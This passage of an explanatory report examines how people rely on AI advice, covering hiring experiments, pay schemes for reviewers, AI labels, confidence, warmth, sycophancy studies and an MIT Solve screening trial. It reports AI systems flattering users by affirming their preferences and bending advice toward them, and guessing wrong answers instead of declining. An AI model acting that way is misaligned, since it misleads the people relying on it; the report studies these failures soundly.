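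The design is less useful for judging whether people behaved unreasonably. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants didn't know that. They may have judged it by other chatbots that answer factual questions well, and the researchers found that several leading models got most of these film questions right. A person who has just received a plausible answer also has more reason to give one than someone who hasn't. If the answer is usually right, fewer people saying "I don't know" would be an improvement.

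The study also doesn't show how often such mistakes happen with the chatbots people normally use, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right. For the film producer, the study is a warning that once the chatbot has picked one of the three scripts, she could easily forget the option of funding none of them.

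### Recruiters with a better AI

Participants in both sets of experiments had to guess how good the AI was. In Dell'Acqua's working paper on hiring, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the participants were professionals who knew how good it was. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could compare each decision with a test score.

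Some recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had an AI with one of three accuracy levels: right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or essentially always. Their instructions included its accuracy rate. They reviewed 12 practice applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI, and then 32 that counted. The figures below come from Dell'Acqua's regressions, which adjust for differences between recruiters and applications.

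| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with a very good AI "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a worse AI can therefore lead to better decisions. The evidence on accuracy is weak. On yes-or-no decisions, the one-point difference between the 75 and 85 percent groups could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, but it is only borderline statistically significant.

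The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75 percent AI spent ten seconds longer. This doesn't quite fit the image of people dozing off, because recruiters seem to have put in their ordinary effort with the better AI and looked harder when they knew the AI made frequent mistakes.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the same table very differently and would remove the recruiters altogether from a simple prediction task like this one. An employer who accepted all of the better AI's recommendations would have been right 85 percent of the time, and the recruiters' changes lowered that to about 74 percent. With the weaker AI, their changes had little net effect on accuracy.

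For yes-or-no decisions, final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus correct overrides minus wrong ones. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI overrode it in about 26 cases out of 100 and finished nearly 11 points below it, so roughly 18 of those overrides were wrong and 8 were right. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overrode it 15 percent of the time. This suggests that the main problem was relying on the AI too little. But the figures are probably rough. The same calculation for the 75 percent AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe when they were right 72 percent of the time on their own.

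Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Participants were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have affected people. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

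Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger than it is. In Dell'Acqua's table, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua's theory may be sounder than the experiment used to test it. In the model, a person who makes the effort to check a case is certain to get it right. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI's recommendation has an 85 percent chance of being right, checking is worthwhile because it leaves her with 0.9 instead of an expected 0.85. If the chance rises to 95 percent, she does better to accept the recommendation. The more accurate AI therefore lowers the accuracy of her decisions from 100 to 95 percent, even though she makes the best choice both times. This result depends on her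 checks being very reliable, and the recruiters' checks in the experiment weren't.

### When skipping the check makes sense

A person who decides for herself bears both the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake. Suppose an AI is wrong with probability *p*, and an error that gets through costs her *L*. She chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into checking, from 0 to 1. She catches an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs her *e*²/2, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. She does best to increase her effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which happens at:

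*e* = *Lp*

Suppose the most effort a reviewer can put into checking is 1. If an error causes a loss of 5 and the AI is wrong one time in ten, her best effort is 0.5. If a new version is wrong one time in 50, her best effort falls to 0.1. Checking less after a real improvement is therefore appropriate, and a company that sees its staff spending less time on reviews hasn't necessarily found a problem.

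But the same low effort can have worse causes. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and she believes it is wrong one time in 50, she will put in an effort of 0.1 when she should put in 0.5. This is over-trust, and better information about the AI's record would correct it. Or she may know the true error rate but be checking on behalf of a company that loses 5 from each error while she loses only 1. She will again put in 0.1, and her supervisor would see the same hurried review, but telling her more about the AI's mistakes won't help.

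Over-trust may also be hard to correct from experience. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in 100 and a reviewer catches half its errors. After 50 cases, there is about a 78 percent chance that she has caught none. If she concludes that the AI is better than she thought and checks less, she will catch even fewer errors, and the AI will seem more reliable still. This follows from the arithmetic, but the experiments here can't confirm that people behave this way, because each lasted only one short session.

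### Why paying for accuracy stops working

If a reviewer has too little at stake, her employer might pay her for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. In their "human-AI contracting paradox", as a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes it, reviewers must spend effort checking output that is almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result.

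Suppose the employer can't see how carefully the reviewer works, only whether the final output is right, and pays her *R* for each correct one. With the same effort and cost as before:

chance that the output is right = 1 − *p* + *pe*

reviewer's expected gain = *R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at a rate of *Rp* and her cost at a rate of *e*. She stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of *e*, the employer must therefore pay *R* = *e*/*p*. If the employer wants an effort of 0.5, enough to catch half the AI's errors, the costs are:

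| AI error rate (*p*) | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per output | Errors prevented per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 100 | 22.50 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9.75 | 25 | 390 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

The reviewer's effort costs her 0.125 per output in every row. In the lower rows, she receives nearly all the money for answers that the AI got right and she would have approved anyway. When the error rate is 0.01, a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the reward 99 times in 100, so only a very large reward makes it worth her effort to check for the remaining error.

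Random spot checks don't solve this. If the employer verifies one output in ten and pays only for those, the reward for each must be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that with any payment proportional to the number of correct outputs, the expected cost grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. They also consider more complicated schemes, such as a bonus for passing a threshold or for agreeing with other reviewers, but none can keep the cost from growing without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

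The proven minimum for the complicated schemes grows much more slowly. If the reviewer cares only about her average pay, the minimum rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 0.2 to 0.01, it roughly triples, while the cost in the table rises about 22-fold. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a scheme much cheaper than a flat reward for each correct output, but it also doesn't show that anyone can design one as cheap as the minimum.

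The result also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If an employer could fine the reviewer 50 for each error that gets through, she would put in the same effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 0.01, and her expected fine would be only 0.25 per output. But at an error rate of 0.001, the fine for each error would have to be 500, and an employee may be unable to pay that or unwilling to take a job with that risk. Losing a job or professional licence may work somewhat like such a fine.

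According to the Wharton summary, a company in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, so that people know which work to check. In the terms used for the budget proposals, that would make discrimination easier, and a reviewer could leave most of the output alone.

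### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose another way to pay reviewers to check carefully. The employer deliberately replaces a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pays the reviewer a bonus for each of these she corrects. Because she can't tell which answers were replaced, she has to check them all with the same care.

If the employer plants errors at a rate *ρ* and pays a bonus *b*, the reviewer's expected gain is *ρbe* − *e*²/2, and her best effort is:

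*e* = *ρb*

The checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With errors planted in 5 percent of cases and a bonus of 10 for catching one, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong one time in five or one time in a thousand. The expected bonus is 0.25 per case. Getting the same effort by paying for correct outputs took 49.75 per case at an error rate of 0.01.

Planting errors makes the AI look much less reliable to the reviewer than it is. If its real error rate is 1 percent and the employer plants errors in another 5 percent of cases, about five in six of the errors she sees are fake. This is like giving a recruiter a weaker AI to keep her alert, except that the employer knows where the planted errors are and can correct any she misses.

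People who check an AI also spoil some of its right answers, which mattered a great deal for the recruiters but is missing from the model. Suppose a reviewer catches half the AI's errors but wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, she fixes 10 and spoils fewer than two. If it is wrong on one in 100, she fixes half an error on average and spoils about two right answers, so the employer pays for checking that makes the results worse.

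A bonus only for catching planted errors could encourage reviewers to reverse the AI's recommendations without reading them. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who reversed every recommendation would correct all the planted errors and collect every bonus. To prevent this, the employer would also have to include cases where the AI is known to be right, and pay only reviewers who leave those answers unchanged.

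Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, where it needed roughly 70 to 80 percent less money to reach equally precise estimates. The tests used simulated reviewers and assumed that their effort followed the formula. Savings of this size therefore depend on real people responding to pay as the model predicts, which the tests didn't examine.

Planting an error also requires knowing the right answer. A film company could change a budget figure in a chatbot's summary of a script, or add a false statement that the film rights are available, and see whether the producer notices. An investment firm could alter a company's reported debt. Neither could plant a wrong choice of script or share, because nobody knows yet which choice is wrong. Old cases with known results might help, but a producer would probably recognise a script that became a famous film, and one film's takings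 are weak evidence of whether funding it was a good decision. A producer could therefore catch every altered figure and still accept the chatbot's choice of script without question.

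## How an AI's label, tone and agreeableness invite deference

Effort and pay only partly explain why the producer might accept the chatbot's choice of script. She also knows that the answer comes from an AI. The answer sounds confident and friendly, and it may match preferences she has revealed. Experiments show that each of these features can change how people respond to advice, though not always in the AI's favour.

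### The AI label

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report in *Trust and reliance on AI* that people over-rely on advice simply because they know an AI produced it. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, often with worse results for themselves or others.

In *Overtrust in Algorithms*, an earlier outline of the project, Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023) describe a game they designed to detect over-trust. A player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple whatever the partner receives, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over 10 dollars gets back either 15 dollars or nothing, and so gains on average only if the partner returns money more than two-thirds of the time. In one round the player also gets advice based on the partner's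 past decisions, labelled as coming from an expert or from an AI. Because the advice appears only once, players have no experience showing that it is better than their own judgment. The researchers therefore treat following strongly counterintuitive advice as a sign of over-trust.

Professionals can be affected too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. A checklist showed which answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

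When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The remaining error was therefore about 14 percent larger with the AI label. The widely reported figure of 22 percent comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between teachers and puts the gap at 0.30 points. Neither percentage is the share of teachers who failed to correct the error. On average, teachers removed 54 percent of the original three-point error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47 percent when they thought an AI had. The label's effect was modest, but the teachers had all the evidence they needed on the page, as Skitka's students did in the flight simulator.

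When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read an AI's strictness as competence. The evidence for this is indirect, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark. They also rated the AI's ability below the human's whether the mark was harsh or generous, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. If producers react like these teachers, they may find it harder to overrule a chatbot's rejection of a script than its praise.

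An AI label can also make advice less attractive. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults personal finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation were the same in each style. Some participants saw a true source label, some saw a false one, and some saw none. Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, and on eight of ten when there was no label. The AI-style advice scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher for overall quality when it was falsely labelled as non-AI than when it had no label.

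This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two experiments. Kapadia and colleagues asked people what they thought of the advice and whether they would rely on it, while Klingbeil's team and the teacher study recorded what people did. People's answers can differ from their behavior, as they did for Skitka's pilots.

The AI label may matter mainly because people use it in place of a track record. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to work out who was lying. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know its quality, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected AI to be good at the task. Participants recovered once the experimenters told them how accurate the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality.

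Other information about an AI can also reduce reliance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short personal texts with an AI's suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's "values" that the researchers compiled from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions on subjects such as trust and religion. Seeing the chart cut the AI-written share of the texts by an average of 20 percent. The chart contained no information about accuracy, but it may have reminded people that the suggestions came from a particular point of view.

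### Confidence and guessing

A confident tone is useful only if the AI is more often right when it sounds confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found only a weak link between confident wording and accuracy in the models of 2023. They gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Without special instructions, the models rarely expressed doubt. When the researchers asked them to state how certain they were, most used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong.

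In a follow-up experiment, 25 people saw difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90 percent of the time, and just as often on plain statements with no expression of certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time.

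People also learned to use these phrases when the phrases were informative. Another group of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback, in which the AI sounded sure only when it was right and unsure only when it was wrong. They chose correctly 97 percent of the time. A third group saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, after which the AI's tone again matched its accuracy. In the matched rounds, this group chose correctly only 86 percent of the time. A fourth group, which saw five hesitant right answers instead, reached 98 percent. The groups were small, but the results suggest that misplaced confidence does more lasting damage than misplaced doubt.

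Zhou and colleagues traced the models' tendency not to hedge to their training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model the researchers examined gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train such models, people chose doubtful answers slightly less often than plain ones, but showed no particular preference for confident ones.

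Users may benefit when an AI expresses doubt, even if they dislike it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and were right more often. However, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) note in *The Decision to Verify* that people with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

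A model can also decline to answer instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models scored above zero, and that the highest score was 13. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44.

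Despite that improvement, the leading models still sometimes guess. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rates below come from its reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The last column is an illustration that assumes every model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly.

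| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | Share of all its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

If both models knew the same amount, more than a quarter of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with about one in 38 of the last model's. A user who sees only the answers would find it hard to tell the two apart. But the test covers facts, and a low rate of wrong answers on it doesn't guarantee that a model will admit it doesn't know which of three scripts will succeed.

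### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of a friendly manner. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. Some people got a warm chatbot and others a neutral one. Everyone could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Whether they checked the answers depended mostly on the person, and warmth didn't seem to determine it. Some participants checked regardless of what the chatbot said, and others never did. Consulting a second AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching was not.

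Warmth may matter in financial advice too. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared AI answers to requests for personal advice with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the AI higher for warmth, effectiveness and how willing they would be to seek its advice again. People have good reason to return to the AI if its advice really is better, but warmth also makes bad advice more attractive.

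### Advisers that agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Human advisers also tend to say what people want to hear, so researchers have to compare chatbots with them before calling sycophancy a fault of AI in particular. An earlier comparison by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that AI was more sycophantic, but most of its human answers came from Reddit, where people expect an argument.

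*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those with an adviser recorded an initial preference before the conversation.

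ChatGPT affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Both very rarely challenged people outright. People noticed that ChatGPT was more inclined to agree with them, yet they rated it as considerably more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the humans. Its agreeableness may not explain all of the difference in ratings, because it also wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

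The AI's own suggestions also moved toward the users' preferences. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the decision with no user present, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a user, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Some of this shift may be sensible, since a person who needs the money has a good reason to keep it, but it means a user can't treat the suggestion as an independent opinion.

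Final donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be chance. People rated the AI's advice highly, but the experiment gives no clear sign that it made them more selfish. This result doesn't show that agreement is harmless, because an adviser who endorses a person's first idea will usually leave the decision unchanged, even when the idea is bad. There is also no correct donation against which to judge a mistake.

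### Why an echo is worse than random error

Suppose a producer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about scripts and is right on 70, and an adviser is also right on 70. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of hers, they will agree on 58 scripts and both be right on 49 of those, so she can be about 84 percent confident in a decision they agree on. She has reason to look again at the other 42 scripts, because they include 21 of her 30 mistakes.

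Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and her adviser always repeats her opinion. The adviser is also right 70 percent of the time, but its agreement gives her no information because it agrees even when she is wrong. Her chance of being right is still 70 percent. If she believes the adviser is independent, she will think her chance is 84 percent.

| Adviser | Adviser's accuracy | Number of her 30 mistakes it disputes | Chance she is right when it agrees |
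|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 21 | 84% |
| Independent but less accurate | 60% | 18 | 78% |
| Repeats her view four times in five, otherwise independent | 70% | 4 | 72% |
| Always repeats her view | 70% | 0 | 70% |

The independent adviser that is right only 60 percent of the time is more useful here than the more accurate one that echoes the user's opinion. An accuracy test would favour the echoing adviser. Detecting the echoing would require checking whether the advice changes when the user's stated opinion does.

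An independent adviser, unlike one that echoes the producer, gives her disagreements to check. The 70 percent adviser disputes 21 of her correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so she gains only if looking again helps her tell them apart.

An AI can echo a user's preference only if it can infer what the user prefers. The producer who had no favourite script gave the chatbot little to agree with, unless she described one script more fondly than the others. The chatbot is more likely to echo a producer who names her favourite first. Kokje's face-matching experiment suggests that people are less likely to follow an AI if they form a view before asking it, but telling the AI that view could undo some of the benefit.

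### Authority projection in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show how people respond to advice that researchers give them, while *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do when they choose their own questions. The team, some of whom work at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025.

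The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential". Separately, they looked for circumstances that might make the harm more likely. One is "authority projection", in which a person treats the AI's guidance as superior or definitive. In a mild case, the person tells the AI that it is the expert on a subject. In a moderate case, the person regularly places its judgment above their own. In a severe case, the person treats it as a ruler or a god; some users called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

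Severe cases of every kind were rare. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Severe authority projection appeared in more than one in 10,000, far fewer than the roughly one in 300 that involved severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. When people handed over decisions that depended on their values, the decisions were most often about personal relationships, but many were about money or careers.

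These rates don't measure how often people treat an AI as an oracle in the everyday sense. A producer who asks which script to fund and then funds it may never write anything submissive, so the classifier, which works only from what she writes, could miss her deference. The classifier also wrongly flagged some conversations for authority projection in which the user demanded that the AI call *them* "Master". The researchers don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

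In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This finding concerns the three risks, not authority projection itself. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that people had acted against their values or adopted someone else's moral judgment. Ratings remained above average when people had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

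Developers train models on people's preferences, so a model could learn to give answers that please users immediately and harm them later. A film producer can give a recommendation a thumbs-up the afternoon she receives it, perhaps two years before she learns how the film did. Sharma and colleagues tested for this problem with a preference model (a reward model of the kind Zhou's team examined) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little when it had more answers to choose from. The preference model therefore didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but training a model with it probably wouldn't remove disempowering answers either.

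### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to avoid flattery, support independent thinking, and not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, give honest criticism instead of empty praise, and leave the final decision to the user.

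The evidence that models follow these rules is mixed. The Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, yet of the test questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 percent rather than no answer. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50 percent, although the constitution calls for well-judged confidence. Some of these errors may not break the rules, because the model may have had good reason to think it was right. But Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4 percent, which shows that a leading model can guess far less. On flattery, ChatGPT-5.5's 87 percent rate of affirmation is hard to interpret, because agreeing with a reasonable plan to split a prize isn't necessarily sycophantic. The change in its suggested donation is stronger evidence that users' preferences influence its advice.

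Simply asking models to hedge more would make it harder for users to tell which answers to check. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of the manager's 100 budget proposals and expresses doubt about 25 of its recommendations, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. By checking only those 25, she can examine three-quarters of its errors. If it expresses doubt about all 100, the warning no longer helps her choose which to check, and she will probably learn to ignore it. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

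Refusing to make recommendations also has drawbacks. If the AI left every decision to the manager, she would be right on only 70 proposals, ten fewer than if she always followed its advice. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1 percent, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably achieves it by declining most of the questions it can't answer. A low rate of guessing is of little use if the model rarely gives a useful answer. Anthropic's constitution likewise counts needless caveats and evasive answers as failures.

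For many creative and financial questions, an AI could avoid both problems by stating what its recommendation depends on. It could advise the theatre director to stage the revival if his main aim is to fill seats, and the new play if he wants to put on work that no other theatre will. He would get the forecast and a usable recommendation, but would still have to decide what the theatre is for. Users may or may not reward such an answer. The raters in Zhou's data preferred plain statements to ones that expressed doubt, and a conditional recommendation may sound doubtful too.

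## Choosing creative work on an AI's recommendation

If a chatbot wrongly tells the film producer that the rights to the second script are free, somebody can show her the contract. But she can't look up whether the script's slow opening will earn the audience's trust, so when the chatbot gives that as a reason, she mostly has to judge how good it sounds. On questions of taste, people end up relying on how well a recommendation is written, where on other questions they would rely on evidence.

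Researchers usually score creative choices against an expert panel's ratings or a record of what audiences clicked on or watched. Both are useful substitutes for a right answer, but a panel's ratings reflect the taste of a few people, and audiences click on many things they don't admire.

### The MIT Solve experiment

The most detailed evidence on choosing ideas with an AI comes from MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that runs annual competitions for social ventures. It received over 2,200 applications in 2024, more than its staff could comfortably screen. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment on the first round of screening, where people decide only whether an application deserves a proper review. The 228 evaluators were 72 Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and 156 students. They made 3,002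 decisions about 48 applications that the researchers drew at random from the 531 entries to a health challenge.

Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes for each application. In one condition, they had no AI recommendation but could open an AI-written summary of the application. In another, they also saw whether OpenAI's GPT-4 would pass or fail the application on each of five criteria. In the third, they saw the same recommendations with a rationale of about 200 words for each.

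Solve's screeners regarded three of the criteria as objective: whether the venture had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge, and depended on technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. This grouping is imperfect, since anyone can check whether an application is complete.

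The AI passed 20 of the 48 applications, or 42 percent, while evaluators without its advice passed 68 percent. It was instructed to reject anything that didn't clearly meet the criterion, and the researchers set its pass mark so that more than half the applications would fail, as the organisers wanted. Its strictness was therefore a policy choice, and evaluators who moved toward its judgments were partly adopting that policy.

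| AI's recommendation | Applications | Agreed, no AI advice | Agreed, bare recommendation | Agreed, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All | 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Recommendations without a rationale raised agreement with the AI by 19 percentage points. Evaluators also agreed more often when the AI recommended a pass, so they weren't just becoming harsher. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, also reports an overall effect of 19 points and stresses that it was strongest for rejections. That is true in percentage points, but rejections also had more room for change. The AI cut disagreement with its passes by nearly half, from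 22 to 12 percent. With a rationale, it cut disagreement with its subjective rejections by slightly less than half, from 76 to 44 percent.

Rationales made no detectable difference when the AI passed an application or failed it on objective criteria. When the AI failed an application on subjective criteria, they raised agreement by a further 12 points. This would fit with people checking a reason when they can and otherwise judging it by how it reads, but the result rests on only 17 applications. Overall, the AI influenced Solve's experts about as much as it did the students.

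The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for 1,959 of the decisions, as a rough measure of how closely people engaged with an application. The 2024 draft concludes that when the AI failed an application on objective criteria, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had the rationale. Its estimates support a weaker conclusion, because people in all three conditions who clicked more on these applications tended to reject them more often. This pattern was weaker among people given rationales than among people given no advice, so the gap between the two groups narrowed as clicks increased. That suggests the AI had less influence on people who looked more closely, but doesn't show that looking more closely made them overrule it. Boussioux says in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically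 than others did and mostly ended up agreeing with the AI.

### Whether the choices got better

To measure quality, the researchers had Solve judges rate the 48 applications separately. The better the screening, the more the ratings of passed applications should exceed those of failed ones. The gaps below come from the regressions in the 2024 draft. For scale, average ratings were around 3.5 to 4.

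| Judges' rating | Gap, no AI advice | Gap, bare recommendation | Gap, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

People given either kind of AI advice did better than people working alone on all four ratings, and the 2025 version reports the same overall result. It also reports that adding rationales did not improve quality over bare recommendations, even though it made people more likely to follow the advice.

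*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the newest version finds that bare recommendations improve decisions and that recommendations with rationales don't. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, says that this version counts each decision as right or wrong against the verdicts of four experts. The benefit of advice with rationales may have disappeared because the way of judging decisions changed. Every version has found that bare recommendations help, and none has found that adding rationales improves decisions further. But the 3,002 decisions were about only 48 applications, so they are much weaker evidence than decisions about 3,002 different applications would be.

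The 2025 version also reports "concerning evidence" that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* for applications that the AI rejected but experts rated highly. Evaluators overrode the AI about 80 percent of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and 40 percent when they also saw its reasons. Wright likewise reports that rationales substantially increased the number of good ideas people turned down.

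The fall from 80 to 40 percent is far larger than the fall from 56 to 44 percent for subjective rejections in general. Rationales may harm the best applications most, or the figure may be unstable because so few applications fit the description. The AI rejected only 28, and experts presumably liked a minority of those. Good applications also aren't necessarily unconventional. In the 2024 draft, evaluators who had rationales identified innovative applications better than evaluators who had no advice. There is fair evidence that rationales keep some good ideas from being selected, but only a hint that unconventional ideas are affected most.

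This kind of mistake is also the hardest for a funder to discover. When a strong idea fails at the first screening, the funder never sees how it would have turned out, just as the producer never learns what the other two films would have earned. Other reviewers, and eventually the public, will still judge a weak idea that gets through.

### Reasons as persuasion

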